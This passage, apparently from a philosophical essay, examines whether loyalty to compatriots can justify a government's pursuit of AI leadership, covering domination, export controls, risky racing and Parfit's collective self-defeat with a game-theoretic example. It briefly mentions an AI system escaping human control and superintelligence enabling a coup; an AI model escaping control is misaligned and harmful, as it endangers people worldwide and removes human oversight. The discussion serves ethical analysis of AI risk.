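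On this account, people owe the duty to the nation and help individual compatriots only as a way of fulfilling it. The duty is therefore quite unlike a mother's duty to her son. The account also invites the objection that gratitude is the wrong kind of attitude. In his lecture *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, MacIntyre (1984) observes that we have good reason to be grateful to many people and institutions without owing them loyalty. If a foreign foundation paid for a scholar's education, the scholar should thank it and perhaps give it money one day, but need not take its side in disputes.

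*How Is Patriotism a Virtue?* (Lu, 2020) draws on an idea from Thomas Aquinas that might justify special concern for compatriots. Aquinas treated something like patriotism as part of piety, the virtue of honoring the "sources of our being". This sets the nation apart from ordinary benefactors, such as a foundation that pays for a scholar's education but did not make her who she is. However, many of our sources are foreign. An English speaker counts in numerals from India and may pray to a god first worshipped in the Middle East.

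The debt also doesn't have to last for life. McMahan calls it extreme to think that birth alone creates a loyalty that even emigration cannot end. Few people think Einstein, who was born in Germany, was a traitor for helping the United States defeat the Nazis.

### Dividing duties owed to everyone

Goodin's own account begins with the fact that the law lets governments do some things to their own citizens that they may not do to foreigners, even though we tend to assume that a special tie entitles people to better treatment. Compatriots can expect more help than foreigners, but sometimes less protection from harm. A government may conscript citizens who live abroad, but a long-standing rule of international law forbids it to conscript foreigners who live in its territory. It may dam a river at the expense of citizens downstream, but not if the river crosses a border and the people harmed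 are foreigners. The same is true of factory fumes.

He explains the pattern by what he calls assigned responsibility:

1. Everyone has general duties to help and protect everyone else.
2. People often fulfill such duties better if each of them takes charge of particular cases.
3. States do this by each taking charge of its own citizens.
4. So each state should put its own citizens first, as long as the system serves everyone.

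If hundreds of people on a crowded beach rush in to save one swimmer, they will get in each other's way and several may drown. It is better to appoint a lifeguard. The lifeguard's special duty is the duty everyone has to rescue people, assigned to one person. Hospitals likewise give each patient a particular doctor, because patients would do badly if every doctor divided their time equally among them all.

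Martha Nussbaum, a leading cosmopolitan, defends local attachments in much the same way. According to Bascara, Nussbaum thinks we should look after our own children instead of dividing our attention among all the world's children. Our children don't deserve care more than others do, but humanity is better off if people care for those around them. Like other impartial defenses, hers fails when helping one's own would do less good overall, whereas Miller can still give compatriots some extra weight in those cases.

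Such cases are common, because the system of states does not serve everyone. Miklós, following Charles Beitz, finds it implausible that the world does best if Mozambique and Switzerland each look after only their own people, when their resources are so unequal. He adds that equal starting shares would not be enough, because markets would soon produce new injustice unless global institutions corrected it.

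Goodin mostly agrees. He says that a state with too many people for its resources should receive more resources, and that all states share responsibility for refugees whom no state protects, much as doctors share responsibility for a patient whom a clerical error has left off all their lists. A government may press its own citizens' claims hard only if everyone else also has a competent protector. Since many people don't, Goodin concludes that giving priority to compatriots is "often—perhaps ordinarily—wrong," even though his is the most systematic impartial defense of the practice.

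McMahan objects that accounts like this give the wrong reason. Parents could hardly believe that they are responsible for their children only because it is administratively efficient. This objection is convincing about parents, but less so about compatriots. Suppose someone tells a taxpayer that she pays for pensions in her own country, and not abroad, because the world's pensioners do better if each country pays for its own. She may find this explanation impersonal, but it doesn't demean her relationship with her compatriots, since nearly all of them are strangers to her. Goodin would add that he meant to make compatriots less special, so pointing out that his account does this is no criticism.

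### Shared subjection to one state

Compatriots are also subject to the same laws, which a state enforces whether or not they like them. Blake (2001), in *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy*, argues that liberals can be impartial about everyone in the world and still care about economic inequality only within each state. Caney, in *Coercion, Justification and Inequality*, breaks down a later version of the argument, from Blake's book *Justice and Foreign Policy* (2013), roughly as follows:

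1. A state's legal system coerces everyone under it, through property and contract law as well as criminal law.
2. Coercion invades people's autonomy, so the state must justify its laws to them, by showing that they would have agreed to those laws in a fair hypothetical contract.
3. People making such a contract would insist on limits to economic inequality.
4. Nothing coerces people in a comparable way across the whole world.
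5. So this argument for equality applies among fellow citizens but not between citizens and foreigners.

Blake also argues that a state may coerce people only if they can take part in making its laws, which they cannot do on fair terms if some are far richer than others. No coercive government exists at the global level, so there is no global democracy that inequality could make unfair.

Caney doubts that the need to justify coercion leads to economic equality. A government could justify its coercion by winning an election, by giving its reasons in public and answering objections, or by relying only on reasons that citizens with different religions and philosophies can share. Of these, only the election might commit it to economic equality, and that is the argument from democracy again. *On the surprising implications of coercion theory* adds a dilemma. If people need the state's coercion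 for their own autonomy, that need fully justifies the coercion. If they don't, sharing out money more equally can't make up for it.

Caney says that even if the argument works, it shows only that *one* reason for equality is limited to fellow citizens, and other reasons may still apply abroad. He thinks inequality matters mainly because it gives people unequal chances in life, which is as true for a child born in a poor country as for a poor child at home. Blake sometimes says that his is the best or the only argument for equality, but Caney finds nothing in the premises to support this. At other times Blake claims only to have a plausible reason for equality that does not apply directly abroad, which is quite defensible. Fellow citizens could then have a claim on each other that foreigners lack, though foreigners could still have strong claims of their own.

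The argument concerns how citizens' shares compare with *one another*, so people misread it when they cite it as a defense of putting one's own country first. It would not support a policy that made all citizens richer in the same proportion at foreigners' expense, because the relative gaps between citizens would stay the same. Klosko, in *Cosmopolitanism, Political Obligation, and the Welfare State*, likewise finds no clear connection in Blake's work, or in a similar argument by Thomas Nagel, between coercion and a preference for compatriots in redistribution. The argument also seems to cover foreign residents, since they live under the same laws as everyone else.

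### Morality learned in a community

All the arguments so far take morality for granted and look for a place in it for compatriots. MacIntyre sets out a more radical possibility, in which people depend on their community for morality itself. He presents it as the best case for patriotism without saying that it succeeds. It has three premises, and he says that everything turns on whether they are true:

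1. People can grasp moral rules only in the form that some particular community gives them.
2. What justifies the rules is the good life that people actually share in particular communities.
3. People become moral agents, and remain so, only with their community's support.

If all three are true, someone who lost her community would probably lose her grip on morality too. Loyalty to the community, even to the point of dying for it, could not then conflict with morality in the way impartialists suppose.

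Impartialists answer that where people learned morality matters no more than where they learned arithmetic. A child may first learn to honor her parents in the way her village does, but she can later understand the general rule and use it to criticize the village. MacIntyre replies that the goods that make moral rules worth following are always particular. People enjoy *this* family life and *this* work, among *these* neighbors. Yet he grants that they might benefit equally from similar ways of life in other communities. That concession seems to damage his argument, since emigrants commonly find new communities and remain as decent as they were.

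MacIntyre takes more seriously the objection that a patriot has to put something beyond criticism. A patriot can criticize the government, but not the nation as a project that links a people's past to its future. MacIntyre tests this on Adam von Trott, a German patriot who joined the small conservative opposition to Hitler. Trott wanted to replace Hitler without destroying the Germany founded in 1871, so he stayed and worked inside the country. This required him to appear loyal, which unavoidably strengthened the Nazi cause. The Nazis executed him after the 1944 attempt on Hitler's life. MacIntyre regards the overthrow of Nazi Germany as one of the very few causes that were plainly in the best interests of mankind, and Trott's patriotism set him partly against it.

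A patriot can respond that a nation's own standards may condemn its rulers. The Nazis, for example, betrayed a German standard of honor when they persecuted Jewish veterans who had won the Iron Cross. But MacIntyre admits that patriots will not always notice such a betrayal, and he thinks nobody can refute the charge that patriotism is a permanent source of moral danger. He thinks patriots are also right that impartial morality is dangerous, because every state needs soldiers who will risk their lives without first judging each war from a neutral standpoint, and a country of consistent impartialists could not defend itself.

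The argument also doesn't show that a nation of hundreds of millions teaches anyone right from wrong. The community that did so may have been a family, a town or a church. MacIntyre himself doubts that modern states play this role. He thinks patriotism is irrational toward a country that has replaced its true history with a fiction, or whose members are held together only by self-interest, and that all modern bureaucratic states tend toward the second condition. A patriot who relies on this argument therefore has to show that her own country is an exception.

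### Welfare, security and national primacy

Someone who cares about her compatriots may want them to live well or be safe from attack, or she may want the nation to have primacy, meaning more power or wealth than any other. Only one nation at a time can have primacy, but any number can be prosperous and safe.

A reason to favor someone may apply to only some of these concerns. Davis argues in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* that many ties are limited in scope, like the tie between colleagues. I have reason to help a colleague with his work, but no reason to fund his athletic ambitions over other people's. Davis thinks ties between compatriots are limited in scope too.

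McMahan's history of the family suggests that even strong partiality does not require primacy. Great families once fought each other for power and thought themselves superior by blood. Most families in Western societies have given this up, and their members are as devoted to each other as ever. He would like nations to change in the same way.

Primacy could still matter as a means if a nation needed it to be safe. MacIntyre's account comes closest to supporting primacy for its own sake, because a nation's project might include leading the world. But his premises concern what a community needs to sustain its members' moral lives, and communities have done that without leading others.

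| Ground | Permission or duty | Nation or state | Concern it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of national ties | Duty | Nation | Welfare, and the security of the nation's self-government |
| Shared history of producing good | At least a permission | Whichever group produced the good together | Welfare |
| Reciprocity | Duty | Mostly the state; the nation where people sustain a culture together | Welfare, and security where people share the burden of defense |
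| Gratitude | Duty, owed to the nation itself | Nation | The nation's survival, and its members' welfare as a result |
| Assigned responsibility | Duty, if everyone else has a capable protector | State | Welfare and security |
| Shared subjection to coercion | Duty | State, including its foreign residents | Fair shares among people under the same laws |
| Morality learned in a community | Duty | The community that sustains morality, which may not be a modern state | Security; primacy only if the community could not survive without it |

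## Whether partiality can license dominance or risk to outsiders

Suppose that at least one of these grounds holds, so people may give their compatriots extra weight. That still leaves open what the extra weight allows. A government that favors its own citizens in AI can do at least four different things:

- spend more on its own people, for example by paying for AI tutors in its schools but not in schools abroad
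- withhold a benefit from foreigners, such as a drug that its AI systems discovered
- gain power over foreigners, through a lead so large that they cannot refuse its demands
- expose foreigners to a risk of death, as the minister does by dropping the testing rule

Each is harder to justify than the one before it. "Every government puts its own citizens first" is a reasonable defense of a school budget, but it doesn't settle whether a government may risk foreigners' lives.

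### Helping one's own and harming others

McMahan thinks parents have the most freedom to favor their own children when they are giving benefits. A mother may buy her daughter an expensive bicycle even if the money would do more good spent on toys for poorer children. Most people would also let her save her own child rather than two strangers. But she may not kill an innocent child, even if her own two children will die without that child's organs. McMahan expects the limits on favoring compatriots to be stricter, because the tie between them is weaker.

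Thomas Pogge, in *Cosmopolitanism*, offers an explanation of this pattern. He accepts that people may help relatives before neighbors, neighbors before other compatriots, and compatriots before foreigners. But he thinks negative duties, which are duties not to harm people, differ from positive duties to help them. He makes two claims about the negative duty not to violate human rights:

1. It is equally strict whoever the victims might be. Nobody may take greater risks with drunk driving abroad on the ground that the people on the road there are only foreigners.
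2. When it applies, lesser reasons drop out altogether. An official who is choosing between bids for a public contract should not give a friend's bid a *little* extra weight. She should give the friendship none.

If Pogge is right, the minister's loyalty to her compatriots isn't even a weak reason to violate foreigners' rights.

Pogge argues that someone can owe her compatriots more without owing foreigners less. He says that Samuel Scheffler and David Miller both assume otherwise, but that people are often free to choose whom to help. Someone who meets two beggars may give to either, even on a whim. If one of them, Jane, later becomes a friend, the giver has to put Jane first, but the other beggar has lost nothing he was owed. Pogge isn't sure that this reasoning always works, and he allows that special ties may sometimes reduce what we owe to distant strangers. He relies only on the narrower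 claim that they do not reduce the duty to respect strangers' human rights.

The bicycle example tests that claim. The mother may buy her daughter the bicycle, but she may not drive past the neighbor's children at twice the speed limit to reach the shop before it closes. Perhaps she may drive somewhat too fast if her daughter is bleeding and the hospital is far away. But we would let a stranger driving the girl there take the same risk, so the injury excuses the speeding regardless of whose daughter she is.

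*Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, by Davis, discusses a case from Hurka that is harder for Pogge to answer. An attacker threatens a girl, and the only way to save her is to throw a grenade that will also kill an innocent bystander. Hurka thinks a stranger may not throw it but her father may, even if it kills more than one bystander, as long as he isn't aiming at them. If so, partiality can weaken the duty not to harm, at least when a child's life is at stake and the harm is a side effect. It is much harder to believe that someone may do the same for a compatriot. David Lefkowitz denies that anyone may throw the grenade to save a compatriot if it will kill a foreigner. Even Miller, who defends national partiality, thinks it would be wrong to divert a runaway trolley from a compatriot toward a foreigner.

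Pogge also relies on a moral difference between harming people and failing to help them. Daskal (2013), in *Confining Pogge's Analysis of Global Poverty to Genuinely Negative Duties*, quotes Pogge's example of a rich person who keeps $80 instead of sponsoring a child in Mali, who predictably dies. Pogge thinks this is less wrong than killing the child for $80. The philosopher Joshua Cohen objects that if we could end severe suffering cheaply, asking whether we caused it is a "theological distraction from a moral disgrace". Cohen's objection doesn't help a government justify racing, because if failing to help is as bad as harming, the government has less freedom to withhold benefits from foreigners and gains no freedom to endanger them.

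### Does AI leadership fall within the scope of nationality?

A defender of national partiality might accept these conclusions about trolley and grenade cases and still think AI is different, because nations compete in it *as nations*. Davis argues similarly about war. Critics such as Lefkowitz reason that if shared nationality can't justify killing a foreign bystander in ordinary life, it can't justify giving compatriots' lives extra weight in war. Davis rejects this inference, arguing that the tie between compatriots, like the tie between colleagues, gives people reasons only about some goods and in some settings.

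Davis thinks nationality can give people reason to favor compatriots with a wide range of goods, including health, safety and education, but mostly when they act through shared institutions. Suppose a plane crashes on a remote island, and one survivor can hand out scarce supplies. She has a special reason to favor her brother, but not a compatriot. If a ship from her country's navy arrives with room for only some of the survivors, its crew has a reason to take their compatriots that the crew of a fishing boat from the same country would lack. Outsiders can also make nationality relevant. If terrorists attack a resort because the guests come from a particular country, those guests gain a reason to look after one another. War usually has both features, since states fight through shared institutions and often attack people for belonging to the enemy nation.

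By this standard, much AI policy falls within the scope of nationality. A government that pays for AI tutors or protects the power grid from cyberattacks uses shared institutions to look after its citizens' education and safety. Pursuing leadership in AI for its own sake is more doubtful. Davis suggests that whatever justifies a tie also sets its limits, and hardly any of the usual grounds support national primacy.

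Nationality is even less relevant to the risk of losing control of AI. An AI system that escaped human control would endanger people regardless of nationality, so they would be more like the survivors on the island than like citizens at war. A government might still rescue its own citizens first, as the navy does, but the navy didn't cause the crash, so its example doesn't justify a government in creating the danger.

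Even when a case falls within the scope, the reason may be too weak to justify much. Davis concludes only that shared nationality is relevant in war, and doesn't argue that it is strong enough to justify serious harm to foreigners. One of the paper's examples suggests that this would be hard to show. An attacker is about to remove Bob's life-saving medical device, and the only way to stop him is to throw a grenade that will also kill two foreign bystanders. On Davis's account, a compatriot of Bob's may not throw it if Bob owns the device privately, but perhaps may if the national health service provided it. Davis defends this result, while insisting that war changes the relationship much more deeply. But it is hard to believe that who supplied the device could make it permissible to kill two innocent people. It seems more likely that the health service gives Bob's compatriots an extra reason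 to help him, and that the two deaths easily outweigh it.

### Domination as a wrong in itself

According to republican political philosophy, a country that gains power over others can wrong them even if it never uses that power. This tradition dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US Republican Party.

*Digital Domination* (2025) sets out the definition of domination given by Philip Pettit, the best-known modern republican theorist. One person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere in the other's choices at will and without being held to account. Wood explains in *Republican International Relations* that nothing in such a relationship forces the stronger party to respect the weaker party's interests.

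Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, imagines a benevolent colonial government. Its subjects have good laws and don't bully one another, but only because their rulers happen to mean well, and the rulers could treat them very badly if they chose. Pettit thinks these people are not free, because free people can look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference. He extends this ideal to whole peoples, and thinks no state should dominate another people.

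If one country gained a decisive strategic advantage in AI, most of the world would be in the position of colonial subjects. Brazilians, for example, might live well for decades, but they would depend on the goodwill of a foreign government they could not vote out or resist.

Domination comes in degrees, so a decisive lead in AI might worsen it even though strong countries have always been able to hurt weak ones. For Pettit, the extreme case is power to interfere without penalty, difficulty or opposition. A great power that attacks a small country today risks sanctions, a long insurgency, or war with the country's allies, and a decisive lead in AI might remove those risks. Other critics, such as Ian Carter, measure unfreedom by how likely interference is, so they would worry less about a leader with a good record. Even they should worry about a lead that lasts for generations, though, because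 nobody can guarantee how governments will behave in 2100.

If the republicans are right, gaining power over foreigners wrongs them, rather than just failing to help them. This wrong is less serious than killing them, but a government can't defend it merely by pointing out that people may put their compatriots first.

### Replies in defense of a dominant lead

The most convincing reply appeals to self-defense. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) attributes competition between states to the need for security in a world with no central authority, rather than to a desire for dominance. Republican theorists should have some sympathy for this, since a people that builds power to avoid domination is protecting its own freedom. But if its government then gains a decisive lead, the rival's citizens can complain that they are now the ones exposed to domination.

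Self-defense also does little to justify endangering countries that threaten nobody. If the minister's race with a rival raises the risk of a worldwide catastrophe, Brazilians are in the position of the bystander near the grenade. They might accept some added risk if the rival would otherwise dominate them too, but then the minister can give them a reason they share, without appealing to partiality.

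Another reply is that somebody will dominate anyway, so it had better be us. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of the race to superintelligence, accepts that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance if the United States kept its liberal and democratic character, but questions whether winning would preserve that character. Whichever company, project leader or part of the security establishment controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as foreigners, which would make a successful coup far more likely. Amadori and colleagues also doubt that a state that won would necessarily remain stable. If these worries are right, an American who supports the race so that Americans will be in charge may end up with no more say than a foreigner.

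*The Domination of States* raises the more general objection that dominating a state, representative or not, also means dominating its people as a whole, even if the aim is to free them from an undemocratic government. The paper denies that greater individual freedom could make up for this, because domination is an ongoing relation of power, not an act that we can weigh against its results. This seems too strict. If people really must live under one of two powers, and one is much crueler, it matters a great deal which they get. But they will still be living under somebody else's power, so the milder government should give that power up, or let others control it, as soon as it safely can.

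Finally, the leading country could promise to share the benefits, as Aschenbrenner wants the United States to do with China. This would answer foreigners who complain that they get nothing, but it would not answer the objection to dominance, since a benevolent colonial government also shares benefits. An arrangement can also harm people while leaving them better off than before. Daskal reports Pogge's example of the Jim Crow laws, which harmed African Americans even though living under them was far better than slavery.

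Foreigners would have more reason to trust a promise that they could enforce. Pettit calls this kind of protection "antipower", which *Digital Domination* describes as reciprocal power over the people or institutions that govern one's life. Other countries might have antipower if they controlled machines or materials that the leading country needed to make chips. They would have to secure it early, because a government with a decisive advantage could break its agreements.

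### Export controls, hoarding and racing

Export controls are the easiest of these policies to defend. A country that refuses to sell its own chips is usually just withholding a benefit, and foreigners have no general right to buy advanced chips. It is harder to defend a government that also stops other countries from supplying them. In *Crisis Nationalism*, Beaton, Gadomski and colleagues (2021) discuss the American government's attempt during the COVID-19 pandemic to claim the world's available stock of remdesivir, an antiviral drug. They think this blocked other countries' access to the drug rather than merely failing to help them. A government that pressed foreign suppliers not to sell chips that hospitals abroad needed would be doing something similar.

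A government may use the controls to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, or to gain one itself. Only the defensive purpose avoids the republican objection. Because the same rule can serve either purpose, it would help if the government said how large a lead it wanted and when it would relax the controls.

Scarcity is a weaker excuse for keeping the gains from AI at home than for keeping vaccines. Miller thinks that in a flu pandemic, a government with limited vaccine may treat its own vulnerable citizens first, even if some foreigners are more vulnerable. But he adds that a government that neglects foreigners' basic needs because of scarcity must work to make those needs easier to meet in future. For vaccines, Beaton and colleagues suggest economic aid and suspending patents, so that other countries can make their own. Each dose of vaccine protects only one person, but any number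 of people can use copies of the same AI model if they have enough chips to run them.

A country's power to favor its own people may also have an unjust origin. Beaton and colleagues cite an estimate that rich countries, with 14 percent of the world's population, had secured 53 percent of the most promising COVID-19 vaccines. If unfair advantages made these purchases possible, partiality can't justify them, just as a thief can't justify keeping stolen money by spending it on his children. Pogge (1996) likewise argues in *The bounds of nationalism* that the priority people may give to compatriots is too limited to justify existing inequalities between countries. In the case of AI, people all over the world wrote the text and code from which the models learned, which gives foreigners some claim to share in the gains, though it is hard to say how large a share.

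Racing is the hardest to defend, because it combines a bid for power with a risk of death. If the catastrophe in the minister's example would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, her extra percentage point of risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about 77 million of them abroad. By comparison, a drunk driver's chance of killing anybody on a single trip is far below one percent.

The minister could reply that people constantly impose risks on each other without asking, and that nobody could get the consent of 8 billion people. This is true, and a rule against every unconsented risk would forbid ordinary driving. But a careful driver poses only a tiny risk, and even people who never drive benefit from roads and trucks. The minister's risk is much larger, and most of the people who bear it would gain little from her country's lead. They would have much less to complain about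 if she could show that going faster made everyone safer, perhaps because the rival would be more reckless, but her faster course makes a catastrophe more likely.

Her own citizens face the same risk as foreigners, so she might also say that she treats everyone alike. But her citizens stand to gain more from the lead, and they can vote her government out. To test her claim, we can imagine that the whole world is her country and that her present compatriots live in one province with 4 percent of its people. Would she expose the whole country to an extra one percent risk of destruction to give that province a better chance of leading the rest? If she would refuse, then she is relying on the drunk driver's excuse in the real case, where she accepts the risk only because most of the people who bear it are foreigners.

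## What follows if every nation may favor itself

If loyalty to compatriots gives the minister a reason to seek a lead in AI, it gives a minister in the rival country the same kind of reason. Anyone who accepts universalist nationalism must therefore allow both ministers to favor their own nations.

### Why both rivals may try to win

If Americans may favor the United States, Chinese citizens may favor China. This causes no trouble with most goods. Both governments can build schools for their own children, for example. But the two main contenders for primacy in AI cannot both achieve it, and permission to seek it is useless to a country with no chance of winning, such as Brazil.

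Permitting both the United States and China to seek primacy in AI creates a conflict but not a contradiction. Both players in a chess match may likewise try to win, since permission to try doesn't guarantee success. *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (Adams 1989) makes a similar point about a theory that tells everyone to pursue their own interests. Someone who holds it is like a coach in a competitive sport, who never promises that her advice will work better if the other team follows it too. A contradiction would arise only if every nation had a right to primacy, because the world would then owe both countries something that only one of them can have.

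If every nation may favor itself, an American who favors her own country can't object to China's ambition to lead in AI on the grounds that it puts Chinese people first. She can still object that China's government endangers other countries, or would treat them badly once it had the lead. She needs evidence for those objections, however, and foreigners can ask the same questions about her own government.

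In a post quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the real danger to AI safety is letting another country set the world's standards. Finance ministers in Beijing, Tokyo and Paris could write the same sentence about their own countries. If Bessent was only expressing loyalty, they have no reason to agree with him, and he has no reason to be indignant when they don't. If he meant it as a claim about safety, he would have to show that American standards are safer than Japanese and French ones as well as Chinese ones.

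### Parfit's argument that partial morality can defeat itself

When rival governments each try to win, both can end up worse off than if neither had tried. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979), and at greater length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that cases like this reveal a fault in ordinary morality.

Under what Parfit calls common-sense morality, we should give priority to people with whom we have special ties, such as our children, clients and fellow citizens. This priority has limits, since I should not save my child from a bruise rather than save a stranger's life. But common-sense morality gives different people different aims, which can conflict. Suppose that two parents who cannot communicate each have a child facing two harms. Each parent can prevent either the lesser harm to their own child or the greater harm to the other's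 child. Whatever the other parent does, each parent's own child will be better off if that parent helps them. But if both parents help their own child, both children suffer the greater harm, whereas if each had helped the other's child, both would have suffered only the lesser one.

In Parfit's terms, a moral view is directly collectively self-defeating if it is certain that when everyone successfully follows it, everyone's aims under it are worse achieved than if nobody had. The parents applied their morality correctly. Parfit says governments face such cases too, because there are several ways in which all of them can put their own citizens first and leave all their citizens worse off. Acting on someone else's behalf doesn't avoid the problem. If two prisoners would do badly by each looking after himself, they will do just as badly if they hire lawyers who each look after their own client.

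His argument against the ordinary view is roughly this:

1. In some cases, if everyone gives priority to their own people, everyone's own people end up worse off.
2. Morality is a collective code, an answer to the question of how we should *all* act, so it must succeed when we all follow it.
3. So a morality that tells us to give priority in these cases needs revision.

The second premise explains why Parfit judges morality more harshly than self-interest. Everybody can also end up worse off when each person does what is best for himself, but a theory of self-interest is only meant to describe what is rational for each individual.

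Parfit proposes a modest revision. When giving priority to our own people is self-defeating, we should ideally all stop. In practice, each of us should stop if we believe that enough others will too. "Enough" means the smallest group whose joint restraint leaves each member's own people better off than if nobody had held back. In a race between two countries, that group must include both. Parfit's example is poor fishermen with hungry children and declining fish stocks. Each should limit his catch if he expects enough others to do the same, even though his own children would eat slightly better if he cheated.

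Parfit makes an exception for love. Two strangers might each have four children in mortal danger, and each be able to save either one of their own or three of the other's. Loving parents may find it impossible to leave all their own children to a stranger, so they save two children in total when they could have saved six. Parfit thinks we should accept this, because it would be worse if parents didn't love their children. But he doesn't excuse governments, which he thinks ought to be able to stop giving priority to their own citizens when this would be better for all their citizens. That seems right, since governments don't love their citizens the way parents love their children.

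If the parents could communicate, common-sense morality itself implies that they should make a joint promise. Each would promise to help the other's child if the other promised the same, because making this promise is the best thing either can do for their own child. A treaty to slow down AI development would be a promise of this kind, and a minister could sign it solely out of loyalty to her compatriots. She would still have to find out whether the rival nation was keeping it.

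### Replies to Parfit

According to Adams, the philosopher Arthur Kuflik replied that common-sense morality needs no revision, because it already requires the fishermen to agree on a limit and forbids cheating while the others hold back. Parfit conceded the point. Adams also rejects the second premise. He finds it "implausibly romantic" to judge a morality by what would happen if everybody followed it perfectly, since nobody ever will. He would rather ask what happens when a society teaches a code and people follow it as imperfectly as they usually do. This reply does little to defend national partiality, though, because governments do follow the rule of putting their own country first.

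Adams has a stronger objection, which is that Parfit's argument covers only cases in which partiality leaves everyone worse off. In many conflicts, some people's children or compatriots gain from partiality while others lose. Parfit accepts this limit. He notes that most of us could not want a world in which nobody helps strangers in distress, but that rich and powerful people with bodyguards could. A country with a large and secure lead in AI might likewise be content for every nation to favor itself. So Parfit's argument gives Americans who are confident of winning safely little reason to reject national partiality. It is most convincing if the rivals are close or if the race endangers the winner too.

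In *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, Hammerton (2020) defends Parfit's solution and extends it to other agent-relative theories. He discusses a case from Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau in which Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children unless somebody intervenes. Each has a drug that can prevent either one of their own killings or two of the other's. If the duty not to kill requires each of them to minimize their own killings, they treat themselves and kill two children each. If they treat each other, they kill one each. Collective self-defeat therefore isn't confined to favoring family and friends.

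A critic could say that Parfit's extra rules are ad hoc, since they apply only where the trouble arises. Hammerton answers that it is legitimate to repair a plausible theory to meet a serious objection. He also says Parfit has a deeper reason for the repair, which is that people go wrong when they consider only what each of them does and ignore what they do together. Hammerton admits that some philosophers dispute this. He adds that if critics such as Kuflik are right, the rules were already part of common-sense morality, so they are not ad hoc.

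Whether the condition is a revision or was there from the start hardly matters for national partiality. Either way, if mutual restraint would be better for both peoples, a government can't cite its duties to its own citizens as a reason to race against a rival it expects to hold back. But Parfit's revision doesn't require any government to hold back alone.

### A worked example

Parfit shows that partiality can be self-defeating, but how much partiality does it take? Suppose that two governments must each choose between racing and restraint, and that these invented numbers measure how well each country's people do:

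| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Home country restrains** | Home 3, rival 3 | Home 0, rival 4 |
| **Home country races** | Home 4, rival 0 | Home 2, rival 2 |

A government that races when the other doesn't wins the lead. If both race, neither gains much of a lead and both face more danger, so each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 3. The outsider weight, *w*, is how much a foreigner's welfare counts relative to a compatriot's. It is 1 for an impartial government and 0 for one that ignores foreigners. Each government scores an outcome by adding *w* times the rival's payoff to its own.

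If the rival restrains, then:

- restraint scores 3 + 3*w*
- racing scores 4 + 0*w*, which is 4
- racing is better if 4 > 3 + 3*w*, so if *w* < 1/3

If the rival races, then:

- restraint scores 0 + 4*w*
- racing scores 2 + 2*w*
- racing is better if 2 + 2*w* > 4*w*, so if *w* < 1

A government with a *w* below 1/3 would rather give one unit of good to its own people than three units to the rival's, so it races whatever the rival does. If both governments are like this, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does what is best by its own standard, so both race and score 2 + 2*w* each, when mutual restraint would have given them 3 + 3*w* each. This is Parfit's self-defeat, and it happens even though both governments put their own citizens first.

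If *w* is between 1/3 and 1, each government prefers to restrain if the other does and to race if the other does. This is an assurance problem. Mutual restraint is stable, because neither side wants to be the first to break it, but mutual racing is stable too. The outcome depends on trust, and we can work out how much trust each government needs. Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint is the better bet if

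*p*(3 + 3*w*) + (1 − *p*)(4*w*) > 4*p* + (1 − *p*)(2 + 2*w*),

which simplifies to *p* > 2(1 − *w*)/(1 + *w*). A government that counts a foreigner for half a compatriot must be more than 67 percent sure of the rival. One that counts a foreigner for 0.8 needs to be only about 22 percent sure. So the more a government cares about the rival's people, the less it has to trust the rival's government.

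The two governments need not be equally partial. If China's *w* were 0.2 and America's 0.5, China would race regardless, and the United States would race in response. The United States would also race if it mistakenly believed China was that partial, even if both governments preferred restraint.

Different payoffs would change these thresholds. The example also leaves out everyone who lives in neither country, which is probably its most important omission. Suppose that each country that races lowers the rest of the world's payoff by 2 units, and that both governments give that payoff weight *w* too. Racing against a restrained rival is then better only if 4 − 2*w* > 3 + 3*w*, which means *w* is below 1/5. Racing against a racing rival is better only if 2 + 2*w* − 4*w* > 4*w* − 2*w*, which means *w* is below 1/2. A government with a *w* of 0.6 is still partial, but it would hold back even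 if its rival raced.

### Reading the contest as a stag hunt

Game theorists also call the assurance problem a stag hunt, after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone. Each does best to join the stag hunt if the others will, and otherwise to go after a rabbit.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, think that competition in AI is more like a stag hunt than a race, partly because people can share AI models without using them up, as they do with DeepSeek's open models. For them, the stag includes gains from commerce and the avoidance of dangerous mistakes. They are right about the uses of AI, but two countries still can't share first place. If each government wants primacy for its own sake, they have no common goal to cooperate on. The comparison works only if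 both mostly want their people to be prosperous and safe.

Other researchers disagree about which game this is. *The Manhattan Trap* treats a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance problem, arguing that racing is too dangerous even for a selfish state. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This division is plausible, but hard to maintain if a country gets ahead by skipping safety work.

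*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how one model can produce several games. Two self-interested states each choose to pause or race, and racing is assumed to carry a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be, how far apart the two are, how much the winner gains and how uncertain the technology is. If the states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If they fear it too little, both race, especially when they are almost level. Between these extremes, there are conditions under which each will pause if it trusts the other to. The leader may also pause while the follower races, hoping to overtake, so the leading country's caution may not be enough. In this model, fear of catastrophe has the same effect as concern for foreigners in the worked example, so a more impartial government is not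 the only way out of a prisoner's dilemma.

### Is China making the same claim?

With the payoffs in the table, almost any partiality justifies the United States in racing if its rival is racing. If the rival is holding back, racing is justified only when *w* is below 1/3. Americans who want to race usually assume that China is racing too.

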